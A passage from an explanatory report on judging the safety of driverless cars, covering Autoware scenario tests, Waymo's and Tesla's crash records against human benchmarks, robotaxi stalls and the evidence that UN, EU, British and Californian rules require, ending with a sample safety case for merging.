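| The ego vehicle turns right | fail | fail | 32.4% |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | fail | fail | 78.8% |
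| A pedestrian uses a crosswalk | pass | pass | 0% |
| The ego vehicle enters a roundabout | pass | fail | 6.7% |
| Another car enters the roundabout | fail | fail | 45.9% |
| A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | pass | pass | 0% |
| A traffic light changes | pass | pass | 0% |

Four of the 14 verdicts changed. Autoware failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases in 2025 but passed all 36 in 2026. The newer study doesn't explain the differences. The researchers changed the number of cases for several situations and may have used another version of the software. The estimated crash rate and the number of laps are identical in both studies, so the researchers probably didn't repeat the laps.

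Weak or late braking helps explain Autoware's failures. In the roundabout-entry test, the closest of the 14 to a merge, it needed to brake at 3.4 to 4.1 m/s² in the runs that ended in a collision, but it averaged only 2.6 to 3.0 m/s². In the right-turn collisions, its average braking was close to what it needed, but in every run the hardest braking came within the last 1.4 seconds before contact.

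### Too close or too cautious

A pass means only that there was no collision, so Liu and colleagues also rate how cautiously the system drove, as aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative or ultra-conservative. They base the rating on measures such as time to collision, post-encroachment time and the distance to the other road user. If the measures give different ratings, the least cautious rating applies.

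The ratings show that Autoware passed some situations by a wide margin and others narrowly. When a car drifted over from the next lane, about half of the runs were aggressive in the first phase, and in 31 of 108 runs the two cars overlapped lengthwise without touching. When following another car, Autoware kept a time gap of 8.5 seconds in the median run. At 5 m/s, that gap is more than 40 m long, enough for six more cars at the spacing in the earlier merge. A gap that long would keep the car from hitting anyone ahead, but in a traffic jam other drivers would keep moving into it.

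In congested traffic, the scale has the same problem as a fixed near-miss threshold. It counts a time gap below 0.5 seconds as aggressive, so every driver in the slow lane of the earlier merge would count as aggressive. Some of the scale's limits come from traffic rules or measurements of human drivers, but the researchers set others by engineering judgement.

The cases are simple, too. Most involve only one other vehicle or pedestrian, and a car that cuts in holds its speed whatever the ego vehicle does. The test doesn't include moving into a full lane, where the ego vehicle has to find out whether another driver will make room. Liu and colleagues note that the crash types in their test account for 63.3% of reported crashes in the county around Ann Arbor. That figure doesn't measure the share of ways to crash that the test covers, because a single crash type can include situations that require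 different skills, such as a rear-end collision in a queue and one after a cut-in on an open road.

### What a pass can establish

Liu and colleagues choose their test cases so that passing them supports a claim of competency with 95% confidence. Nobody can test every possible cut-in, so they assume that a system which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They count a wider range of cases as similar to an easy case than to a hard one, then pick enough cases for these ranges to cover the whole situation. In their cut-in example, they set the probability that a passed case has no hidden failure nearby to 1, so the stated confidence depends on that assumption.

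Their own results give reasons to doubt it. In the test with a car turning right, one case ended in a collision in one of three runs, and another in two of three. Autoware sometimes braked and sometimes didn't, although the starting conditions were nearly identical. A system that fails a case one time in three still has about a 30% chance of passing all three runs. In the test with an oncoming car, four cases started with times to collision between 2.18 and 2.28 seconds. Autoware avoided a collision in all three runs of one case and crashed in all nine runs of the other three. The cases may have differed in speed and distance, but outcomes can evidently change even when times to collision differ only slightly.

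Without the assumption, a pass is much weaker evidence. If the 36 cut-in cases were a random sample, passing all of them would show only that the system fails fewer than 8% of such cases, at 95% confidence. The assumption is reasonable if the system's outcomes change smoothly with speed and distance, and the true failure rate may then be far lower. Testers could check the assumption by running extra cases between those the system passed.

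The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software on a track, where low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. Tesla's system passed all five cases with a car turning left across its path and all five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Autoware collided in more than half of its simulated runs in each situation. Tesla's results look much better, but five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, even for randomly chosen cases. The track test does show, as Liu and colleagues intended, that outsiders can test a commercial car without its maker's help.

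### Tests that only look for failures

Adversarial search also makes the other cars dangerous, but it aims to find failures rather than measure how often they happen. A program varies the other cars' behaviour and keeps the variations that make the ego vehicle crash or nearly crash. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, for instance, tests a learned driving policy against cars set to difficulty levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.2, the other car changes speed smoothly and hardly affects the ego vehicle.

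If a policy crashes in 40% of episodes at a difficulty setting of 0.8, we can't calculate its crash rate on the road without knowing how often real drivers behave like that. The difficulty setting doesn't give us that probability, so importance sampling supplies it through P(x).

Comparing policies by the number of crashes a search finds can make the more dangerous policy look safer. Suppose a search tests two policies 1,000 times each, using a different kind of cut-in for each policy. The first policy crashes 50 times, but its cut-in happens once per billion miles on real roads. The second crashes 10 times, but its cut-in happens once per 10,000 miles. The first policy would then have one such crash per 20 billion miles, and the second would have one per million miles.

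Search is still a good way to find faults to repair, especially in a learned policy, where engineers can't find them by reading the rules. Importance sampling can also find them. Feng and colleagues picked out instructive crashes from their weighted tests, including one in which the ego vehicle changed lanes to avoid a car that cut in, then hit a second car that also cut in.

If engineers can estimate how often a newly found situation occurs in real traffic, they can calculate a lower limit for the crash rate. For the second policy above, that limit is one crash per million miles, and any other failures would raise the rate. A search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper limit, because another search might find failures it missed.

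## What do the road records of driverless cars show?

Road records show how driverless cars perform among real drivers, so nobody has to assume how often those drivers cut in or refuse to yield. Waymo has the longest driverless record. It started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets. Tesla's driverless record is about 1% as long and supports much weaker claims. Neither company's main comparison separates congested traffic from other traffic.

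The size of any advantage also depends on the human benchmark, which is the human crash rate that researchers compare with the fleet's.

### How to build a human benchmark

A benchmark is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. For human drivers, the crash numbers come from police files and the mileage from traffic counts, neither of which was designed for calculating crash rates.

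A human crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the American totals for 2022 as 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts every crash that one of its cars was in, so the matching human rate is 3.3. Comparing the fleet with 1.9 instead makes it look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles also counts crashes rather than vehicles.

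Many crashes never reach the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. To correct for this, researchers divide the reported number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The correction for crashes that only damage property is larger and less certain. Waymo cites the same NHTSA study for two estimates of the unreported share, 60% and 69.7%. Correcting for these would multiply the reported number by 2.5 and 3.3, respectively.

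Waymo therefore focuses on more serious crashes, and applies the 32% correction only to its benchmark for crashes with any reported injury. Its cars have 82% fewer of these crashes than human drivers with the correction, and would still have about 74% fewer without it.

Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 in its centre, and do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their city average is 3. For a taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 5. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, its rate is 33% above the city average but 20% below what human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment, and also limits the benchmark to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways.

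These choices help explain why published human rates differ so much. Cornelisse and colleagues cite rates equivalent to about 2 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally and 65 crashes per million miles in San Francisco. San Francisco's harder driving conditions can't account for this 32-fold difference. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers there have only 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, and 1.5 times as many crashes in which an airbag deploys. The rate of 65 probably also includes many minor contacts that nobody reported to the police.

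### Waymo's record to June 2026

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) published results for more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March. A later update covers 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June. The table below shows the results for its five cities, with crash numbers calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

| Crash outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
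|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 440 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | 3 | −95% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. The last row is the least precise because it rests on three crashes. That count is compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and some reports arrive after it publishes its data. If two more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

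The table has no separate figure for deaths. Even if there were no deaths, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which avoids arguments about blame. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes also omit them. This treats the fleet and human drivers equally, but the count misses crashes between two cars behind a merging ego vehicle, which are especially likely in a queue. The highway test of Feng and colleagues misses them too.

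Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers. The most recent paper that Waymo lists, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), compares crash rates by crash type over 56.7 million miles. Reviewers checked the method and the data in that paper, but not the later totals for 271.3 million miles. Outsiders can still repeat the calculation, because Waymo publishes its mileage and the reference number of each federal crash report it uses.

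The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it appropriate for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but not for a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober, attentive taxi driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

### From 736 crashes to 159

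Waymo calculates its own results, so outside checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026 using the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024.

Companies testing self-driving cars have had to report far more crashes than human drivers do. Since 2014, California has required them to report crashes with property damage of any amount, and NHTSA introduced a similar national rule in 2021. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot would count as a crash. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those.

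The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, as well as incidents where the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or there was no real crash. That left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes if an airbag had deployed, but no if somebody had complained of pain and left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes passed this test: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies.

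Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in this period, and 64 of their 89 crashes happened while driverless. That is 1.3 driverless crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, so the human rate must be about 4 per million. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82% for a longer period.

The result depends on this filtering. If the 22% also applies to Waymo's driverless crashes alone, its cars had about 290 reported crashes before filtering. Counting all of them would put the crash rate 45% above the human rate instead of 68% below it. Still, the researchers' judgements would have to be badly wrong to reverse their conclusion, because human drivers would have about 200 reportable crashes in 50 million miles, three times the 64 the researchers counted.

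IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the rules don't require companies to report their mileage and the others don't publish it. Without the mileage, we can't tell whether Cruise's 50 crashes are a good record or a bad one. In 2025, NHTSA also raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. A graph of reported crashes per mile spanning this change could show an improvement even if the cars drove no better.

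### Why city differences don't isolate congestion

IIHS found a much smaller advantage in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. It is tempting to conclude that Waymo's cars lose much of their advantage in heavy traffic, but Waymo's own injury figures rank the cities differently:

| Area | Waymo's miles, millions | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) | Difference in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
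|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% | −35% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% | not included |

The last two columns cover different periods and kinds of crashes, so they don't contradict each other. Waymo's cars may avoid most injury crashes in San Francisco while still having many minor ones. But anyone who treats San Francisco as a test of congestion can reach opposite conclusions depending on which column they use.

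The differences between cities also come mostly from the human injury rate. Waymo's own rate is similar in Los Angeles and Atlanta, but its reduction relative to human drivers is 65% in Los Angeles and 87% in Atlanta, because the human rate is 2.6 times as high in Atlanta. Congestion may contribute to that difference, as may speeds, street layout, the number of pedestrians and local reporting habits. In San Francisco, the human benchmark has 3.5 injury crashes for every crash with an airbag deployment, compared with 1.5 in Phoenix. Slow traffic could explain this, but so could more collisions with pedestrians or police who record more minor injuries.

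The Austin result from IIHS mainly illustrates how uncertain estimates from small samples are. If a fleet has 4 crashes where human drivers would have had 3.85, its crash rate is 4% higher than theirs, but 4 crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 72% below to 166% above the human one.

Waymo's adjustment for location doesn't fully correct for congestion, because traffic on the same street changes during the day. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles on a street when it is clear and 6 when it is congested, and do half their driving in each condition, for an average of 4. A fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers in both conditions, but does 80% of its driving when the street is clear, would average 2.8. It would look 30% safer only because it drives less in congestion. A fleet that drives mostly in rush hour would look less safe than it is.

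Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also found that crash rates are generally higher late at night than during the day, so it isn't obvious which way this skews the comparison. A comparison for congested traffic would need crashes and miles sorted by traffic density, for both the fleet and human drivers. The fleet's logs could supply the data for its own cars, but the data for human drivers are harder to get.

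The benchmark leaves out freeways, so Waymo's comparison also doesn't cover merging from a ramp onto a jammed freeway, which many of the simulation studies examined.

### Tesla's zeros

On 22 January 2026, Tesla began running robotaxis without safety monitors, the employees who rode along in case something went wrong. Tesla Mag, a French site that follows the company, summarises Tesla's October safety report in *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Between 22 January and 18 October, the cars drove 3.1 million miles, 68% of them in Austin, and Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that over the same distance human drivers would have caused 9.1 collisions with injuries, 4.1 with an airbag deployment and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist.

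If human drivers would average E events over some distance, a fleet with the same rate would have none with probability e^−E. If a fleet has no events over that distance, the upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/E times the human rate, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for episodes. The table below applies this to Tesla's estimates. The row for deaths uses Kalra and Paddock's national rate, which may not apply to city streets.

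| Event | Expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate | Highest rate compatible with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury collision | 9.1 | 0.01% | 0.33 times the human rate |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% | 0.73 times |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% | 5.8 times |
| Death | 0.034 | 97% | 89 times |

Taken at face value, the zero for injuries is good evidence that the cars are safer than average human drivers on these routes, and the zero for airbags is fairly good evidence. The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is very weak evidence, since an average human driver would probably have had the same result. The record provides almost no evidence about deaths.

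The zero for injuries, however, depends on Tesla counting an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla mentions one crash it excluded, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed the SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. An occupant of the vehicle that started the crash went to hospital. Waymo's method would include a crash like this because somebody was hurt and a vehicle struck the driverless car.

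With one injury crash instead of none, the upper bound rises from 0.33 to 0.52 times the human rate. We can instead keep Tesla's rule and apply it to human drivers too. Tesla's estimate for human drivers is 2.9 injury collisions per million miles, close to Waymo's Austin benchmark of 3.25, which counts crashes regardless of fault. If somebody else hit the human driver in half of Tesla's 9.1 expected collisions, the fair expectation is about 4.6, and the upper bound is 0.66 times the human rate. Either way, Tesla's cars still have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but the margin is less certain.

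They are no better than Waymo's. At Waymo's injury rate in Austin, a fleet would average 1.6 injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, with a 20% chance of having none.

Tesla also reports that 575,000 of the miles were driven during rush hours. If injury collisions were as common per mile then as at other times, human drivers would have had about 1.7 over that distance. A fleet with the human rate would have an 18% chance of having none, and the upper bound on Tesla's rate is 1.8 times the human rate. Even if we count every rush-hour mile as congested, which is generous, the record is too short to show that Tesla's cars are as safe as human drivers in congested traffic.

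In early December, Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it wasn't clear whether this included supervised driving. It probably did, because the counter on Tesla's safety page showed 3.64 million driverless miles on 25 October and had been growing by roughly half a million a week, which would bring it to about 6.5 million by early December. Dividing driverless crashes by all 10 million miles would therefore probably give a crash rate that is too low.

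### What the federal reports add

Tesla's federal crash reports contain more than its safety report does. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 24 of them without a safety monitor. One of those 24 crashes sent someone to hospital and may be the one that Tesla excluded.

The crash counts don't support the claim that Tesla's driverless cars got worse, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have increased faster than mileage. The cars had 3 crashes a month from May to July, then 9 in August and 6 in September, but the fleet was also growing very quickly. In July, Tesla reported just over 380,000 driverless miles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly 2 million by the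 end of September. If the fleet had driven about 500,000 miles by the end of July, it had 18 crashes per million miles up to then and about 10 per million in the next two months. The counts are too small to establish an improvement.

Most of these crashes happened at low speed. Across all 43 reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) gives the same median and a maximum of 29 mph.

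Comparisons with human drivers depend heavily on whether slow contacts are counted. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis, most of which then carried safety monitors, crashed once every 57,000 miles. Electrek said this was nearly four times as often as human drivers, based on Tesla's own figure for human crashes. The robotaxi crashes included backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph and into another object at 2 mph, which few human drivers would report. Compared with the San Francisco figure of one human crash per 24,800 km (15,400 miles), the same robotaxis crashed about a quarter as often as human drivers. Neither comparison is fair, because the first probably leaves out many minor human crashes and the second uses a different city.

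### Slow contacts and cars hit from behind

In a traffic jam, a driving policy is more likely to cause a minor collision than a death, so injury rates leave out much of what can go wrong. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes with vehicles or objects, each vehicle involved changed speed by less than 1 mph. The share is 43% in San Francisco and 34% in Austin. When two cars of equal weight collide and don't bounce apart, each changes speed by half the difference between their speeds, so these are mostly contacts at under about 2 mph. Waymo says it can't estimate a reliable human figure for comparison, so these data can't show whether its cars have such collisions more or less often than human drivers do.

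Its injury data by crash type are more informative about queues:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

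Front-to-rear crashes, the typical crash in a queue, show the smallest reduction and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. This may be because Waymo's cars rarely hit others from behind but still get hit about as often as human drivers do. Each two-car front-to-rear crash has one car that hits and one that gets hit, so human drivers are on each side equally often. A fleet that never hit anyone from behind but got hit at the human rate would therefore have 50% fewer of these crashes, very close to Waymo's 48% reduction.

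The numbers alone don't prove this explanation. Waymo's cars might sometimes run into others but get hit less often than average, or they might brake abruptly and get hit more often. Counting the crashes in which they hit another vehicle separately from those in which they were hit would settle the question. If driverless cars were hit from behind more often than human-driven cars in the same traffic, their own driving would probably be part of the cause, even if the other driver was legally at fault every time.

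The reduction in sideways contacts is the most relevant result for lane changes. The driverless cars had 12 such crashes where human drivers would have had 68. That is impressive, but the figures include only crashes with injuries and cover all traffic conditions, not just congestion.

In July, Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI software, defended the company's record by saying that the reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, describes two such cases from mid-June to mid-July. By September, this was no longer true of every crash. One Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, was stopped in traffic when a pickup truck hit it from behind, and a reversing car hit another at a parking lot exit. But a third, with a passenger aboard, drove over a raised concrete edge in a parking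 lot, crossed the sidewalk and dropped off the curb.

### Stalls

A driverless car that stops in a lane and can't continue may delay hundreds of people without hitting anyone. This is the freezing problem on a real road, and a crash database includes the stop only if a collision follows.

Motorhead found five Tesla crash reports in which a remote operator, a person steering the car from elsewhere, was driving the robotaxi. According to four of the reports, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. Three of the five crashes happened after Tesla removed the safety monitors. The reports show that the cars get stuck, but not how often, because a stall produces no crash report if a remote operator resolves it without a collision. Motorhead found no description of a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Their cars may also get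 stuck, but those companies may handle it in another way.

The delay a stall causes depends heavily on traffic. If a car stalls for 10 minutes in the only lane of a road that carries 900 cars an hour, 150 cars arrive behind it. On an empty street at night, the same stall may delay nobody. A useful record would give the number of stalls per 1,000 miles, how long each one blocked a lane and how much traffic was waiting. It should also include stalls that end when a remote operator helps, because otherwise a company could improve its figures by hiring more operators.

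### What the record belongs to

A fleet's crash rate describes a whole system, which includes any learned driving policy, the sensors, the safety checks, the remote staff and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. The rate doesn't show which of these prevented a crash. Waymo's results also don't cover snow, because its five cities have no appreciable snowfall, and Tesla's robotaxis mostly stay on slow streets and in parking lots. Both records combine results from a period when the software may have changed many times.

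Remote operators make it especially difficult to credit or blame the policy. Tesla's safety report counts collisions that happen while a remote operator is in control, which is right for judging the service. But the record doesn't measure the policy alone, because operators were partly responsible for the three driverless crashes that happened while they were at the controls and for the safe outcome of any difficult situation they handled.

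Another article by Fortune (2026) cites Tesla's figure of one crash per 6.36 million miles for cars using its driver-assistance software under human supervision. That is more than 100 times the distance between crashes in Electrek's estimate for the robotaxis. But the supervised cars do much of their driving on highways and have a driver who can correct mistakes, while the robotaxi count includes contacts at 1 mph. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much worse the software drives without supervision.

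Waymo's record shows that a driverless system can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles of city driving. Many of those miles must have been in heavy traffic, so driverless cars can cope with it at least to some extent. But the record isn't evidence that a different policy is safe just because it is also a neural network. The Tartu policy, for instance, has no proven sensors or remote staff and tends to get stuck, so Waymo's 271 million miles don't make the policy's planned use in Tartu any safer.

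A company could show how much of its record is due to the learned policy by publishing how often a safety check or a remote operator overruled the policy, and what would probably have happened otherwise. Crash records also miss some bad driving. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded the speed limit near schools. None of the reported incidents involved a collision or an injury.

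## What evidence do regulators and safety standards ask for?

Long before a driverless car has a record like Waymo's, regulators have to decide whether to allow it on the road. Most of the newer rules therefore call for the manufacturer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. The rules rarely set a limit on collisions, and they contain little about congested traffic.

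### Three meanings of "safe enough"

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares driverless cars with careful and competent human drivers, and also calls for the cars to make the roads safer overall. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, British law already holds human drivers to the careful and competent standard. That standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. California uses a third test, which is whether the car poses an unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, a risk is unreasonable if society would find it morally unacceptable in the circumstances, so the test sets no numerical limit.

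One policy can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose average drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles and careful, competent drivers have 2. A policy with 3 is better than average but fails the stricter test. Suppose engineers then reduce its rate to 1, so its total passes both tests, but half of those crashes happen in traffic jams, when the car moves sideways into motorcyclists riding between the lanes. If average drivers have 0.2 such crashes per million miles, the policy's 0.5 means it hits these motorcyclists 2.5 times as often as they do. A regulator could justifiably call that an unreasonable risk, even though the car is much safer overall.

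The figure of 2 for careful drivers is invented, because nobody has the mileage data to calculate a real one. Yet under the draft British principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), comparisons with human drivers should use data representative of unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers.

The Department mainly defines careful and competent driving by behaviour. Its ten draft principles include driving predictably, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with other road users. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

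The Department expects that if cars show these behaviours, they will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This is a big assumption for a learned policy, because an examiner who watched the Tartu policy give way at a stop line could easily credit it with a skill it may not have.

### Where the rules stand

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026; the regulation should take effect in early 2027 | Safety case, safety management audit, several kinds of tests, reports after release |
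| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force; current text dates from March 2026 | Scenario tests, safety management audit, proof that simulations are credible |
| British scheme | Act passed in 2024, but the safety principles are still a draft | Careful and competent behaviour in simulation, on tracks and on roads |
| California permits | New rules finalised in April 2026 | Safety case, test miles, reports of collisions and stalls |
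| US federal rules | Manufacturers certify their own cars | Crash reports |

The UN adopted its two texts on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It needed two because many countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, such as the United States, don't. Both texts require a car to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep reporting after release. On 15 October, a UN workshop began discussing how to apply the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

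Approval under the UN regulation doesn't automatically let driverless cars onto public roads, because each country still issues its own approvals, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules also bar a car from relying on a system that modifies itself in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer can still train a policy in advance and install a fixed version, as with the policies discussed so far.

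Britain's consultation on the safety principles ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full scheme.

California has the most specific rules about test driving. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires most manufacturers to drive at least 50,000 miles on public roads, across the conditions in which they want to operate, before applying for a deployment permit. For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one.

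Completing 50,000 miles without a crash would be weak evidence of safety. At the American rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a human-driven car has an 85% chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash. A car that crashes five times as often has a 44% chance. Only some of those miles would be in congested traffic, so they would be even weaker evidence of safety there.

The reports that go with the application may be more useful. For driverless cars, they cover collisions, braking events and "immobilizations" over the previous year. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an immobilization as a stop in an active traffic lane after which the car can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. This captures some of the freezing that crash reports miss, but it leaves out a car that waits ten minutes at the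 end of a ramp and then merges by itself, or one that gets going again after a remote assistant gives it advice without driving it.

Manufacturers must also tell the state about conditions, including traffic, in which their cars can't operate reliably. A company that knows its policy can't merge in congested traffic would have to disclose that. California now requires mileage data as well, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If the state publishes the data, researchers could calculate crash rates for the companies that IIHS had to leave out.

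The US federal government doesn't approve new models before sale, but it can investigate them afterwards and order recalls, and crash reports are important evidence for this. NHTSA has asked to extend its crash-reporting programme by three years with lighter requirements. In a 2026 notice, it also asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, but the UN vote on that regulation doesn't by itself change American law.

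### Cut-ins, merging and simulation

The clearest numerical rule on cut-ins is in an older text, UN Regulation No. 157. It covers automated lane-keeping on motorways and originally applied only up to 60 km/h, which in practice mostly meant traffic jams. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment the other car enters the lane is more than:

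Δv / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here Δv is the closing speed. The formula allows the automated car 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 m/s². The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the automated car is driving at 5 m/s and a car cuts in at 4 m/s, the limit is 0.43 seconds, or a gap of 43 cm. The requirement is demanding, but it covers only the response to another car's lane change.

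UN Regulation No. 79 covers the opposite case, in which the car itself changes lanes, though only under a driver's supervision. The car approaching from behind must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to keep a gap equal to the distance the lane-changing car travels in one second, which is 5 m at 5 m/s. In the merge worked out earlier, the ego vehicle left only 1 m in front of car B. For a 5 m gap, B would have to drop back 8 m instead of 4 m. With the same gentle braking, this would take 9 seconds and 45 m of ramp, compared with 5 seconds and 25 m.

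The new UN regulation has a more general provision against unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a proposal from May to replace "prevent normal interaction" with "allow normal interaction" in the guidance on it, apparently to make clear that a car may sometimes cause others to adjust. This matters in dense traffic because a merge usually makes somebody slow down. If regulators read the provision too strictly, a car that obeys it could get stuck on the ramp, but reading it too loosely could allow a car to make B brake hard.

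The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also sets conditions for using simulation as evidence. The manufacturer has to show what the simulator can do and how accurately it reproduces real data. It also has to show that the simulator's data and algorithms are sound, that its users have enough training, and that it suits the purpose. The guidance for the new UN rules also covers simulation credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

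A simulated merge is accurate only if the other drivers yield as often as real drivers do. Track tests can't confirm this, so the manufacturer would have to compare the simulated drivers with recordings from the kind of junction where it wants to operate.

### A safety case for one merge

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles. It lists what the argument has to cover and asks for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. A safety case consists of claims, evidence for each claim, and reasoning that connects them. For merging into congested traffic, part of it might look like this:

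| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car backs off if the other driver doesn't yield | Scenario tests in which B yields, hesitates or closes the gap | The car carries on in some untested variation |
| Only 1% of drivers refuse to yield | Recordings from the junctions where the car will operate | The recordings miss rush hour |
| Collisions are rare enough overall | Simulation with B's behaviour matched to the recordings | Simulated drivers brake better than real ones |
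| The other claims stay true after release | Logs of refusals, hard braking and abandoned merges | The fleet moves to a city where drivers yield less |

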